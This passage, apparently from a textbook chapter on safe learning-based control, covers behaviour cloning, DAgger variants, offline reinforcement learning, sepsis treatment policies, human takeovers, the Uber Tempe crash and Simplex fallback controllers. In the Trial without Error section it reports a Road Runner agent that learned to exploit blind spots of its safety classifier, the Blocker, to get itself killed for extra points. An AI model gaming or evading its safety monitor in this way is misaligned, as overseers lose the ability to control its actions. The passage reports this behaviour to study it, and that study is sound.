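If the clone misses its braking point by half a second, it is 20 m from the wall at full speed. It could still stop comfortably, but no demonstration shows a vehicle at that distance and speed. In the recordings, the vehicle has already slowed to about 7 m/s at 20 m and has stopped by 15 m. Whether the clone brakes therefore depends on how its network happens to extrapolate.

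A competent driver's consistent avoidance of a region suggests that it is dangerous, and some methods try to infer forbidden states from recordings this way. But a driver who stays 15 m from the wall out of habit produces the same data as one who has to keep that distance.

A network trained on demonstrations can also learn to rely on the wrong cue. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) describes a driving network that receives the car's recent motion as an input. In recordings of human driving, a car approaching a stop sign is usually already slowing down, so the network can learn to continue slowing down but never to start. The team removed the past motion from half of the training examples, which forced the network to use other cues.

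### Adding the missing states

Altering the recordings can fill gaps in them. Dean Pomerleau did this around 1990 for ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a van from camera images. He shifted and rotated each image so that the van appeared to be off course, and computed the steering that would bring it back.

*ChauffeurNet* trained a driving policy on recorded driving, some of it altered to include collisions. Bansal and colleagues at Waymo, a developer of self-driving cars, had 30 million examples from about 60 days of continuous driving, but found that training a policy to imitate them was not enough. The policy would get stuck behind a car parked on a narrow street, or hit it. They therefore moved the midpoint of recorded paths by up to 0.5 m in each direction, turned the car by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth path back to the original end point. Some altered paths ran into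 other vehicles or off the road, and a separate term in the loss penalised the overlap. Altered examples had a tenth of the weight of real ones, so that the network would not learn to swerve. The improved model drove a real car.

The network's input was a map-like drawing of the scene, so moving a car on it was easy and safe. In the wall example, one could shift the driver's entire recorded stop 17 m closer to the wall. Braking would then start 8 m from the wall, giving the 4.5 m/s collision calculated earlier without a real accident, provided that the brakes work the same at both places. If the scene included other road users, the recorded drivers would also have to behave as they did before, but a real driver would probably react to a car swerving towards them.

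Another method, Laskey, Lee and colleagues' *DART* (2017), adds random noise to the supervisor's commands during the demonstration, so the supervisor has to correct small deviations and the recordings include the corrections. The noise should resemble the errors that the learned policy will make. According to *Bayesian Disturbance Injection* (2021), DART alternates between training the policy and adjusting the noise to make the noisy demonstrations as similar as possible to the policy's own runs. When people taught a real robot to grasp objects in clutter, DART performed on average 62% better than plain cloning. On a simulated humanoid, the noise reduced the supervisor's reward by only 5% during collection, whereas DAgger ran policies that earned 80% less than the supervisor.

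*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that adding noise of a fixed size during demonstrations can keep errors from growing exponentially, if the expert can recover from small disturbances. The noise pushes the machine in the directions in which errors would grow, and the expert's responses show how to correct those errors. Nobody has to consult the expert again after the first policy fails. On one simulated running task, adding noise did about as well as methods that repeatedly return to the expert.

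Zhang and colleagues prove that ordinary demonstrations are enough if the machine settles by itself and the policy uses action chunking, which means choosing several actions at a time and carrying them out without measuring the state again. During a chunk the policy cannot react to its own deviations, so it cannot amplify them, and the machine's stability makes them shrink. The policy also cannot react to anything else during a chunk, which is a disadvantage for safety. A vehicle at 10 m/s that commits to half a second of actions covers 5 m before it can respond to a pedestrian.

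Noise small enough to be safe keeps demonstrations close to normal operation. If the noise varied the driver's braking point by a standard deviation of 1 m around an average of 25 m from the wall, the latest stop in 10,000 demonstrations would typically begin about 21 m away. Noise large enough to produce a stop that begins at 11 m would also make some vehicles hit the wall.

### Keeping the demonstrator safe

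Some machines are so hard to control that people cannot demonstrate the task without crashing. Broad, Murphey and Argall (2019), in *Operation and Imitation under Safety-Aware Shared Control*, let a computer share the controls with the operator. The computer has no information about the task and computes only the commands that would keep the machine stable and away from obstacles. Near an obstacle, its command replaces the operator's. Elsewhere, the operator's command goes through if it points in broadly the same direction as the computer's. Otherwise, it is set to zero.

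Twenty people flew a simulated lunar lander in three environments, ten times in each with assistance and ten times without. They completed 96.0% of the assisted flights safely, compared with 38.5% of the unassisted ones. In the narrowest environment, participants who began without assistance had no successful unassisted flights, so only their assisted flights could provide successful demonstrations.

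The assistance also changed what the participants demonstrated. In the first environment, successful flights took 27.0 seconds on average and ended at 7.9 m/s with assistance, compared with 15.5 seconds and 23.6 m/s without it. A policy cloned from the slower, steadier assisted flights could not avoid the obstacles in the narrow environment by itself, but it reproduced the task safely when the same computer continued to correct it. Broad and colleagues recommend continuing the correction because it keeps the lander in states like those in the demonstrations. The safeguard therefore has to stay in place after training, and its quality limits safety both during the demonstrations and when the policy is in use. In this study, the safeguard relied on a model of the lander that the team had also learned from data.

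### How far large collections carry

Recent systems use far more demonstrations than ChauffeurNet did. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained vehicle models on 500,000 hours of driving, about 350 times as much. The models improved predictably as the computing budget grew, including in tests where a model's own actions determined what it encountered next. This is good evidence that scale reduces ordinary errors. Scale helps less with rare events, because something that happens once in 100,000 hours would appear only about five times in the dataset, and drivers would have avoided many of the worst outcomes.

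For robots, the best evidence comes from the π\*0.6 system, whose pretraining data included tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many kinds of robots. After further training on the robots' own attempts and human corrections, it made espresso for 13 hours without stopping and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. Amin and colleagues report that on some of the hardest tasks, this further training more than doubled the number of tasks completed in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate. Even a very large set of demonstrations therefore left many failures on those tasks that practice could remove. They also note that a policy trained by imitation can at best match its demonstrations. The tasks require considerable skill, but a badly folded shirt does little harm, so the results provide little evidence about tasks where practice itself is dangerous.

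### Learning from records without acting

Operating records often include both the operators' actions and the results, such as the energy a plant used or whether a patient survived. Offline reinforcement learning uses these records to look for a better policy than the operators', without trying any actions on the real system. It suits logs from hospitals, factories and data centres, where operators have varied their decisions for years.

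A common method estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward after taking action a in state s. For each recorded step with reward r and next state s′, it moves the estimate towards

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum runs over all possible next actions a′ and γ is again a factor just below 1. The maximum causes the main problem of offline learning, because it includes actions that nobody took in s′. Their estimates are extrapolations, some of them too high, and the maximum picks out those. If ten untested actions all have a true value of 0 and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages about 1.5. The next update then carries this excess back to earlier states. An agent that could act would try the overrated action, get a poor result and correct the estimate. Offline, the mistake remains.

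Suppose the vehicle's records contain only stops that began between 20 and 30 m from the wall, and the reward is higher for arriving sooner. Across these records, later braking gave a higher reward. A model that extrapolates this trend will recommend braking at 8 m because no record contains the collision that would follow.

Pessimistic methods correct for this by reducing the estimated value of actions that the records support poorly. If braking at 20 m has an estimated value of 8 with an uncertainty of 0.5, and braking at 8 m has an estimated value of 12 with an uncertainty of 6, subtracting twice the uncertainty leaves 7 and 0, so braking at 20 m is preferred. This is the same lower confidence bound that SafeOpt uses, applied to existing data instead of the next trial. Uncertainty is hard to estimate for large networks, so *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar,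 Zhou and colleagues, 2020) changes the training itself to lower the estimates of actions that the new policy favours and raise those of recorded actions.

Other methods keep the new policy close to the one that produced the data. Amin and colleagues start from a standard formula of this kind:

π_new(a | s) ∝ π_ref(a | s) · exp(A(s, a)/β)

Here π_ref is the policy that produced the records, A is the advantage, meaning how much better an action is than that policy's average, and β sets how far the new policy may depart from it. Suppose drivers braked late in 10% of cases, with an advantage of 2, and early in the other 90%, with an advantage of 0. With β = 1, the share of late braking rises to 45%. An action that the drivers never took keeps a probability of zero, however high its estimated advantage. In a related method, the π\*0.6 system labels each recorded action as better than expected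 or not, trains on all of them, including poor attempts, and then has the policy produce actions of the better kind.

None of these methods removes the need for coverage, the extent to which the data contain the states and actions that a new policy would use. To measure it, theorists often divide how frequently the new policy would visit each state-action pair by how frequently that pair occurs in the data, then take the largest ratio. If a policy spends 10% of its time in conditions that make up 0.1% of the records, the ratio for those conditions is 100. If it needs an action that never occurs in the records, the ratio is infinite, and no algorithm can tell from the records alone whether the action works or causes a crash. A pessimistic method avoids such an action, which is usually the safe choice, but it cannot determine whether avoiding it was necessary.

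Good coverage of the expert's own behaviour may also not be enough. Zhang and colleagues point out that expert demonstrations cover the expert's policy perfectly by the usual measure, but a clone's errors can still grow exponentially because it visits slightly different states. The negative result of Simchowitz and colleagues also applies to offline reinforcement learning when all the data come from the expert, even if the records include rewards.

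### Estimating the results of an untried policy

Before anyone uses a new policy, somebody has to estimate how well it would do, and in a hospital that estimate may have to come from old records too. This is called off-policy evaluation. Importance sampling, a standard method for it, gives more weight to records in which the operators happened to act as the new policy would. The weight of a record is

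w = Π π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ)

where Π is the product over all decisions in the record, and π_old gives the probability of the operators' choices. The average of w times the outcome is then a fair estimate of the new policy's result, if the probabilities are correct and the operators had some chance of taking every action that the new policy would take.

Suppose the new policy prescribes one action at each of five decisions, and clinicians chose that action with probability 0.1 each time. The chance that a record follows the new policy throughout is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. A record that does has a weight of 100,000, and all others have a weight of zero. A hospital with 100,000 records can expect one match, and has a 37% chance of having none. If exactly one record matches, the estimated survival rate is either 100% or 0%, depending on whether that patient survived.

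The result depends strongly on how often clinicians already chose the new policy's actions. If they did so with probability 0.9 at each of five decisions, 59% of the records would follow the policy throughout, with a weight of about 1.7 each. The share shrinks as treatments get longer. With 18 decisions and a probability of 0.5, it is one in 262,144. A common variant, weighted importance sampling, divides by the sum of the weights. This prevents impossible estimates, such as a survival rate above 100%, but adds no information about a treatment that almost nobody received.

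### Sepsis treatment

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels, but the best doses and timing are uncertain. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) applied reinforcement learning to this problem in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician Learns Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care*.

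"The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care" developed a treatment policy from 17,083 intensive-care admissions and tested it on 79,073 admissions from a separate database. The system grouped patients' conditions into 750 states and chose among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses every four hours. The policy's value, estimated by importance sampling, was higher than that of the clinicians' treatment. In the test data, mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the policy's recommendations.

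The second finding is weak evidence that the recommendations save lives, because doctors give sicker patients different doses. For example, a drug might have no effect, with mortality at 10% among 100 mild cases and 50% among 100 severe ones. If doctors gave it to 20 of the mild patients and 80 of the severe ones, 42% of the treated patients would die, compared with 18% of the untreated. A policy of never giving the drug would then seem to save lives, because patients whose treatment matched it died less often. Analysts can correct for this by comparing patients of equal severity, but only if the records contain everything relevant that the doctors saw.

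Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) had raised this problem earlier the same year in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, which also used sepsis as its example. They warned that importance sampling may make the result depend on very few patients. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) examined the AI Clinician's recommendations for individual patients and disputed the claim that it had learned optimal treatment. Part of the difficulty is that 750 states and 25 dose combinations make 18,750 pairs, many of which doctors rarely or never use.

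In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) studied the narrower question of whether and when to add a second drug, vasopressin, for patients in septic shock. These patients' blood pressure stays dangerously low, and they usually receive the vasopressor norepinephrine first. Because the policy only has to choose one starting time, the records are more likely to contain comparable treatments than if it could change two doses every few hours.

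The team derived a rule from hourly records of 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals. They tested it on another 628 patients from the same hospitals and on 10,217 from 227 hospitals across the United States. Under the rule, 87% of patients would have received vasopressin, compared with the 31% who received it from clinicians. The drug would have been started at a median of 4 hours after the onset of shock instead of 5, and at a norepinephrine dose of 0.20 instead of 0.37 micrograms per kilogram per minute. After statistical adjustment, patients whose treatment resembled the rule had 19% lower odds of dying in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). In a group with 40% mortality, a reduction of that size would correspond to a mortality of about 35%.

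This evidence is stronger than the AI Clinician's because the question is simpler and the result held in hospitals whose data were not used to develop the rule. The result is still an association. Doctors who add vasopressin early may also give antibiotics sooner or watch their patients more closely, and the analysis can adjust only for what the records contain. The confidence interval accounts for chance variation but not for this kind of error. The gap between 87% and 31% also means that the rule would give the drug to many patients whose doctors chose not to, possibly for reasons nobody recorded.

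Only a randomized trial comparing the rule with usual care could separate the rule's effect from the reasons behind doctors' past choices. It would also show how often doctors follow the rule when they disagree with it, and whether giving vasopressin to so many more patients causes harm, such as reduced blood supply to the fingers or gut.

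## Learning from operators who take over

When a new policy controls a real robot or vehicle in a trial, a person can watch and intervene. Intervening can prevent an accident, and it also provides an example of what to do in a situation the policy itself caused. Ordinary demonstrations rarely include such situations.

### DAgger step by step

Ross and colleagues designed DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, to collect those missing situations. It starts from an expert policy π\* and repeats five steps, where i is the number of the round:

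1. Form a mixed policy πᵢ = βᵢπ\* + (1 − βᵢ)π̂ᵢ, which follows the expert with probability βᵢ and the learned policy π̂ᵢ the rest of the time.
2. Let πᵢ perform the task several times and record every state.
3. Have the expert label each state with the action that the expert would take there, no matter who was in control.
4. Add these pairs of states and actions to the data from all earlier rounds.
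5. Train the next policy on the whole collection.

After the last round, the algorithm returns the policy that does best on separate test runs. β is usually 1 in the first round, which gives ordinary demonstrations. After that, β can shrink gradually or drop straight to zero, and dropping straight to zero often worked best in the original tests.

The clone from the previous section missed its braking point by half a second and reached a state that appeared in none of the recordings. Under DAgger, the driver labels that state "brake", and the next policy is trained on that example.

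To see why the error now grows linearly, let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Compare a run by the learned policy with a run by the expert, through a series of hybrids in which the learned policy acts for the first t steps and the expert finishes. Two neighbouring hybrids differ in a single action, and they differ in a state that the learned policy reached by itself. If ε is the learned policy's average error rate in such states, each of the T replacements costs at most u·ε on average, so the total cost J satisfies

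J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + u · T · ε

With ε = 0.001, T = 100 and u = 2, the extra cost is at most 0.2, compared with the bound of 10 for plain cloning. DAgger trains on the states that its own policies visit, so it can make ε small in those states. If no candidate policy can copy the expert in all of them, ε stays large and more rounds do not help.

The bound also depends on u, which is largest close to danger. At 10.5 m from the wall and 10 m/s, the vehicle can still stop in time. If it keeps its speed for another tenth of a second, it is at 9.5 m and no expert can stop it before it hits the wall. If contact costs 1 for every remaining step, u can be almost as large as T, and the bound again grows quadratically with T. Ross and colleagues acknowledge this case.

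The linear bound also applies only to the finished policy. The theorem guarantees that at least one policy in the series is good, but it doesn't limit what the others do while they collect data. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a kart-racing game and in Super Mario Bros., where a crash does no damage. On a real vehicle, the half-trained policy would be driving from the second round onwards. *DropoutDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2017) points out that the original rule lets the learner carry out even a highly unsafe action with probability 1 − β. In that paper's DAgger runs, β was multiplied by 0.63 each round, so after five reductions the learner was making about 90% of the decisions.

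### Who decides when to hand over

Later versions use a test instead of a coin toss to decide when the expert takes control. SafeDAgger, from *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2016), trains a second network to predict whether the learner is about to deviate from the expert, and gives control to the expert if so. This prediction doesn't require querying the expert, so SafeDAgger needed fewer queries than DAgger in simulated driving. It also trained the policy more efficiently.

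Menda and colleagues studied the rule that this network approximates, which lets the learner act if its action is within a distance τ of the expert's. They argue that any single τ is either too strict far from danger or too loose close to it. Suppose the driver would brake at 5 m/s² and the learner at 4. With τ = 1, the learner may act. If it starts braking 30 m from the wall, it stops with 17.5 m to spare, but from 11 m it hits the wall at about 3.5 m/s. Preventing that collision would require a τ below about 0.45, which would also stop the learner from braking at 4 m/s² from 30 m, where that is harmless.

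DropoutDAgger also accounts for the learner's uncertainty. It runs the learner's neural network many times on the same input, switching off randomly chosen parts each time so that the output varies. The learner may act only if a large enough share of these outputs lies within a distance τ of the expert's action. Suppose τ is 1 m/s², the required share is 60%, and the expert driver would brake at 5 m/s². If ten outputs are spread evenly from 0.5 to 9.5 m/s², their average matches the driver's braking, but only two are within τ of it, so the driver keeps control.

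In two simulated tasks, a running robot and a car leaving a room, the learner and expert together earned as much reward under DropoutDAgger as the expert did alone, and the policy learned about as fast as the other versions or faster. Safety was judged by this reward, which measures performance rather than accidents. The rule also needs the expert's action for comparison at every step. A program can supply that easily, but a human driver would have to drive continuously without knowing when the car was obeying.

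*ThriftyDAgger* (2021) requests help much less often. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), the robot requests an intervention when a state is novel, meaning that several separately trained copies of the policy disagree, or risky, meaning that the estimated probability of completing the task is low. The person can do other work until the robot calls. However, the robot has to detect when it is in a state it hasn't learned to handle, and copies trained on the same data can all make the same mistake. If all of them were trained only on dry roads, they may agree on braking at 11 m when the road is wet.

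*HG-DAgger* (2018) lets a human expert decide when to take over from the learner. The learner drives until the expert sees it enter an unsafe region, then the expert takes control and brings it back to safety. Only these corrections go into the training data. Each time the expert takes over, the algorithm also records the learner's "doubt", a measure of its uncertainty. It uses these values to set a threshold above which the finished policy is probably unreliable. An earlier method used such a threshold to decide when the learner could act, but offered no way to choose it.

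A person can recognise dangers that the learner does not, such as a child behind a parked car, so it is better to let the person decide when to take over while the learner still performs poorly. However, someone then has to watch all the time, and the data reflect that person's delays. If the expert habitually takes over late, when the learner's doubt is already high, the threshold for doubt will also be too high.

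### Four and a half hours of blocking

Both kinds of handover produce corrected actions for the policy to copy. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) instead used interventions to build a safety model. The researchers wanted an agent to learn by trial and error without a single catastrophe, which they defined as an outcome that the human overseer finds unacceptable even at the start of training.

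The agents learned three Atari games in which the researchers had declared certain outcomes catastrophic. The agent had to avoid moving its paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting its own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. For the first 4.5 hours, a researcher watched every frame of a slowed-down game. Whenever the agent chose a catastrophic action, the researcher blocked it, substituted a safe one and gave the agent a penalty.

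The program stored each state and proposed action with the overseer's decision. The team trained an image classifier, the Blocker, on these records to copy the overseer's decisions. They set its threshold low, accepting that it would block some harmless actions in order to miss fewer dangerous ones. The Blocker then took over from the overseer for 12 to 24 hours with the game at full speed, and it stayed in place permanently. A blocked action supplies an example of danger without the accident, which partly avoids the circular problem of learning about danger. However, the label is a person's prediction, and nobody finds out whether the accident would have happened.

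The agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game without oversight. With oversight, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker even stopped a different agent that the team had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

In Road Runner the rate fell from 0.005 deaths per frame to 0.0001, so an agent that plays a million frames still dies about 100 times. A well-timed death also lets the agent repeat the first level and earn more points than it would on the second. An early Blocker prevented the usual form of this trick, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote to kill it. The Blocker did not detect the danger, presumably because that part of the screen looked different from its training examples, and the death rate rose almost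 to the level without oversight. The team then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker, and the average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001.

This failure is more worrying than an ordinary classification error, because the agent's rewards led it towards the Blocker's mistakes. The Blocker would have seemed nearly perfect in a test on the agent's early behaviour. Saunders and colleagues suggest further periods of human oversight as the agent's behaviour changes. These would have given the overseer a chance to see and label the new trick.

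All three catastrophes were also easy to prevent at the last moment, because the researchers chose ones that an overseer with no skill at the game could see coming and avert. Losing a point in Pong would have been much harder to prevent, because the decisive mistake often happens hundreds of frames earlier. Braking too late is a similar mistake, because an overseer who reacts only when contact is imminent cannot undo it.

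### Why penalties were not enough

Saunders and colleagues also tried a simpler scheme, in which the agent acts freely but receives a large penalty for each catastrophe. In Pong and Road Runner, they made the penalty larger than anything the agent could earn in a whole game, so a catastrophe could never be worthwhile. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents with no oversight, but they never stopped completely.

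In Pong the team traced this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old knowledge as it learns from new data. An agent that avoids the forbidden zone stops receiving penalties there, so its recent training data no longer includes them. It then has to enter the zone again from time to time to relearn how bad it is. The team tested this explanation by counting how often a trained agent, still protected by the Blocker, attempted a catastrophic action.

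| How the agent picks its actions | Still learning? | Attempted catastrophes per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly, according to its learned probabilities | Yes | 0.012 |
| Always the most probable action | Yes | 0.079 |
| Randomly, according to its learned probabilities | No | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | No | 0 |

Only switching off learning reduced the attempts. Removing random choice did not, so it was not the main cause. In an agent that had already mastered the game, the probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept drifting between one in a billion and 0.3. Freezing an agent prevents forgetting but also stops it from improving, so an agent that continues to learn needs a safeguard that does not change along with it.

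### The labour formula

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time C needed to train a Blocker as

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time a person needs for each observation, ρ is the number of observations for every catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic examples that the Blocker needs. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which gives 15,936 seconds or about 4.4 hours.

The second number was low only because the untrained agent kept trying to enter the forbidden zone. After 200,000 frames it had learned to stay out, and ρ rose to about 100,000. If the agent had been that careful from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 9.6 million seconds. That is about 110 days of watching around the clock, or 333 eight-hour shifts, to teach one very simple rule. The team estimates at least a year of watching for Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent may need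 100 million frames just to reach all the ledges it could fall from.

As an agent improves, its overseer's work becomes less productive. Saunders and colleagues propose agents that look for catastrophes early on, while a person is there to block them, and Blockers that learn from fewer examples. They also suggest calling the person only when the agent approaches a dangerous or unfamiliar region. The program that decides when to call must then never miss a new kind of catastrophe, a requirement the Blocker itself failed to meet in Road Runner.

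### Corrections for robots that are already competent

Today's robot policies usually begin with few obvious mistakes left, the state the Pong agent ended up in. Many are vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The robotics company Physical Intelligence trained one of these models, π\*0.6, with RECAP, a method it introduced in November 2025.

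Amin and colleagues first train the policy on demonstrations of a task and then let the robot try it. People mark each attempt as a success or a failure, and during some attempts an expert watches and takes over when necessary. The team trains a second network, the value function, on all of these attempts. It learns to predict how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for failure. The team uses these predictions to assign the good and bad labels described in the previous section, then retrains the policy and repeats the cycle. They label the expert's corrections as good regardless of what the value function predicts.

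In the cardboard box assembly task, each cycle used 600 unaided attempts and 360 with interventions. If an attempt takes ten minutes, a cycle takes 160 hours of robot time. The number of boxes completed per hour first fell, then reached twice its initial value after the second cycle. The final policy folded and labelled boxes within the time limit in about 90% of attempts.

This result does not show how much of the gain came from the corrections. The robots also improved without corrections on two simpler laundry tasks. Two cycles of 300 unaided attempts at folding T-shirts and shorts raised the number of items folded per hour by 50%. In a stricter test that required the collar to face upwards, two cycles of 600 attempts brought the success rate to 97%. Amin and colleagues use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and to show solutions that the robot would not find by itself. They consider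 takeovers too disruptive and uneven to teach finer points such as speed.

Two methods from 2026 question the rule that a correction is always good. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, observe that people correct some parts of a movement consistently and others quite differently each time. Their system keeps the pretrained policy fixed and trains a small additional policy to adjust its proposals. Another network predicts, for each dimension j of the action, what the human correction would be (âⱼ) and how much such corrections vary (σⱼ). The adjusted action a should then stay within a limit on

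(1/D) Σ (aⱼ − âⱼ)² / σⱼ²

where D is the number of dimensions. The robot has to follow the person closely where people agree and may look for something better where they do not. In one task, the variation differed by a factor of about three between the joints of an arm. A given departure from the human correction therefore counts about nine times as much for the most consistent joint as for the least consistent one.

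BEE succeeded in 91.2% of attempts on average across three real tasks and one simulated task. RLT, which also learns from corrections but does not weigh them this way, succeeded in 57.5%, and DSRL, which cannot use them as corrections, succeeded in 42.1%. The pretrained policy alone succeeded in 38.8%. For two of the tasks, these averages count only the final, delicate phase, and all methods had the same small amount of data. On one of those two tasks, plugging in a phone charger, RLT's success rate rose from 58.3% to 96.7% when it had about three times as much data, so part of BEE's advantage is that it learns faster. During BEE's training, people still controlled the robot for 30.5% of the time on average, and for 65.3% in a task that involved aligning a piece of cloth.

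*ROVE* (2026) deals with humanoid robots, which are harder to take over than a pair of robot arms. The operator wears a motion-capture system and has to match the robot's posture before moving it. Even skilled operators then hesitate, pull the hand back or need time to adjust. ROVE divides each intervention into this adaptation phase and the recovery that follows. Its value function treats the end of the adaptation phase like a failure, so the hesitant movements get no credit for the recovery.

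Over three rounds of training, the success rate rose from 45.0% to 80.0% for wiping a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% for putting bread into a toaster. In the same study, a version of HG-DAgger that copied every corrective action did worse on both tasks than the policy trained only on demonstrations, and its robot often hesitated as the operators had. The tests were small, with 20 runs for the whiteboard and 30 for the toaster, but it is plausible that copying every correction does harm. That would be a serious problem, because more interventions could then make a policy worse.

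ROVE's team can also pause the robot, which is impossible in traffic. When a supervisor sees trouble coming, the robot waits while the operator gets into position, and the team later cuts the pause from the recording.

### The supervisor's reaction time

A vehicle moving towards a wall at 10 m/s needs 10 m to brake, and it travels another 10r metres during its supervisor's reaction time of r seconds. If r = 1.5, the supervisor has to start reacting at least 25 m from the wall.

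Suppose that the learned policy normally starts braking 15 m from the wall. The supervisor cannot know that it has missed this point until the vehicle gets there. If the supervisor takes 1.5 seconds to react, the vehicle covers the remaining 15 m in that time and hits the wall at full speed. A supervisor who reacts in one second still has 5 m left to brake in, and the vehicle hits the wall at about 7 m/s. To prevent the crash, a supervisor with a 1.5-second reaction time has to take over at 25 m, before the policy has done anything wrong, or the policy has to routinely start braking more than 25 m from the wall. Slowing the vehicle down for training also helps, as it did in the Atari experiment. At 5 m/s, the vehicle needs 2.5 m to brake and travels 7.5 m while the supervisor reacts. Saunders and colleagues note that their method is unsuitable for tasks that have to happen fast.

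Late takeovers also spoil the data. If a recorder stores ten states a second and the operator takes over 1.5 seconds after the policy's mistake, 15 recorded states fall in between. A method that treats everything before the takeover as acceptable would learn that those 15 states were fine, even though they include the most important mistake.

### Attention, and the crash in Tempe

These calculations assume that the supervisor is looking. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings on the crash in 2019 in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

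The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was more than 100 m away and travelling at about 19 m/s. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and did not predict that she would cross the car's path. It detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to wait a second before reacting, so that false alarms would not cause sudden braking, and relied on the operator to step in. The warning sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact.

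The operator had spent about a third of the drive looking away from the road, and the board concluded that her phone had distracted her. She looked up about a second before the crash and braked only after it. According to the board, an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. The board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators weakly and lacking measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works. Some months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one, and its managers rarely looked at recordings from the camera facing the operator. Uber had also disabled the car manufacturer's emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving.

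The task itself makes it hard to stay attentive, so firing inattentive operators would not solve this. Suppose a policy needs a takeover once every 10 hours and its supervisor misses 1% of them. That gives one accident per 1,000 hours on average. If the policy improves until it needs a takeover only once every 100 hours, but the bored supervisor now misses 10%, the accident rate stays the same. As dangerous moments become rarer, ρ in the labour formula rises and the supervisor has less reason to stay alert.

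Robotaxi developers have since used supervisors in different ways. Tesla began its service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat, who could stop the car but had no steering wheel. Waymo's cars have no one at the wheel. Their software stays in control but can send remote staff a request for advice, for example about a blocked road. This resembles ThriftyDAgger more than HG-DAgger, because the software determines when a human is consulted. Remote advice can resolve a situation once the car has slowed down or stopped, but it comes too late for a pedestrian 11 m ahead, so the car has to protect people without help in the second or two before a collision.

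## Fallback controllers that can be verified

A human supervisor needs a second or more to react, but a short program can apply the brakes in a fraction of that time. The Simplex architecture uses such a program as a backup for a controller that nobody has proved safe. Engineers call this kind of design runtime assurance. The computer scientist Lui Sha argued for Simplex in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). One of his examples was the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main flight controller and a simpler second one based on the control laws of the older 747.

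A Simplex system repeats the same loop many times a second:

1. The learned controller reads the state and proposes an action.
2. A monitor applies the switching rule, which tests whether the fallback controller could still keep the system safe after that action.
3. If it could, the system carries out the action.
4. If it could not, the fallback controller takes over.

The learned controller may be a large network that changes after every batch of data. Engineers verify only the monitor, the switch and the fallback, which stay the same. The agent can therefore try actions with unknown results, as long as the fallback can still provably keep it safe.

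The recoverable set is smaller here than the set Ω defined at the start, because only the fallback counts as an available controller. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define it as the largest set R for which

s ∈ R ⇒ f(s, β(s)) ∈ R, and R ∩ F = ∅

Here β(s) is the fallback's action in state s, f gives the next state, and F is the failure set. A system that starts in R stays in R while the fallback is in control, and R contains no failure states. If the vehicle can avoid failure only by swerving and the fallback can only brake, the state is in Ω but not in R.

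### Where the fallback has to take over

For the vehicle and the wall, the fallback is full braking, which takes 10 m from a speed of 10 m/s. If 0.2 seconds pass between the monitor's decision and full brake force, the vehicle travels another 2 m first, so the fallback has to take over 12 m from the wall.

That figure is valid only if the brakes always deliver 5 m/s². A verified rule has to use the minimum deceleration that engineers can prove the brakes will deliver.

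| Braking that can be relied on | Distance to stop | Distance during the delay | Takeover distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 10 m | 2 m | 12 m |
| 4 m/s² | 12.5 m | 2 m | 14.5 m |
| 2.5 m/s² | 20 m | 2 m | 22 m |

The monitor must also allow for the worst thing the learned controller can do before the switch takes effect. If the controller accelerates at 3 m/s² during those 0.2 seconds, the vehicle reaches 10.6 m/s, and the takeover distance on the best surface grows from 12 m to 13.3 m. Phan and colleagues describe several ways to build this into the rule. The monitor can shrink the recoverable set by the maximum distance the state can move in one time step, simulate the proposed action for one step, or compute every state the system could reach in that step.

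### Finding the recoverable set with a Lyapunov function

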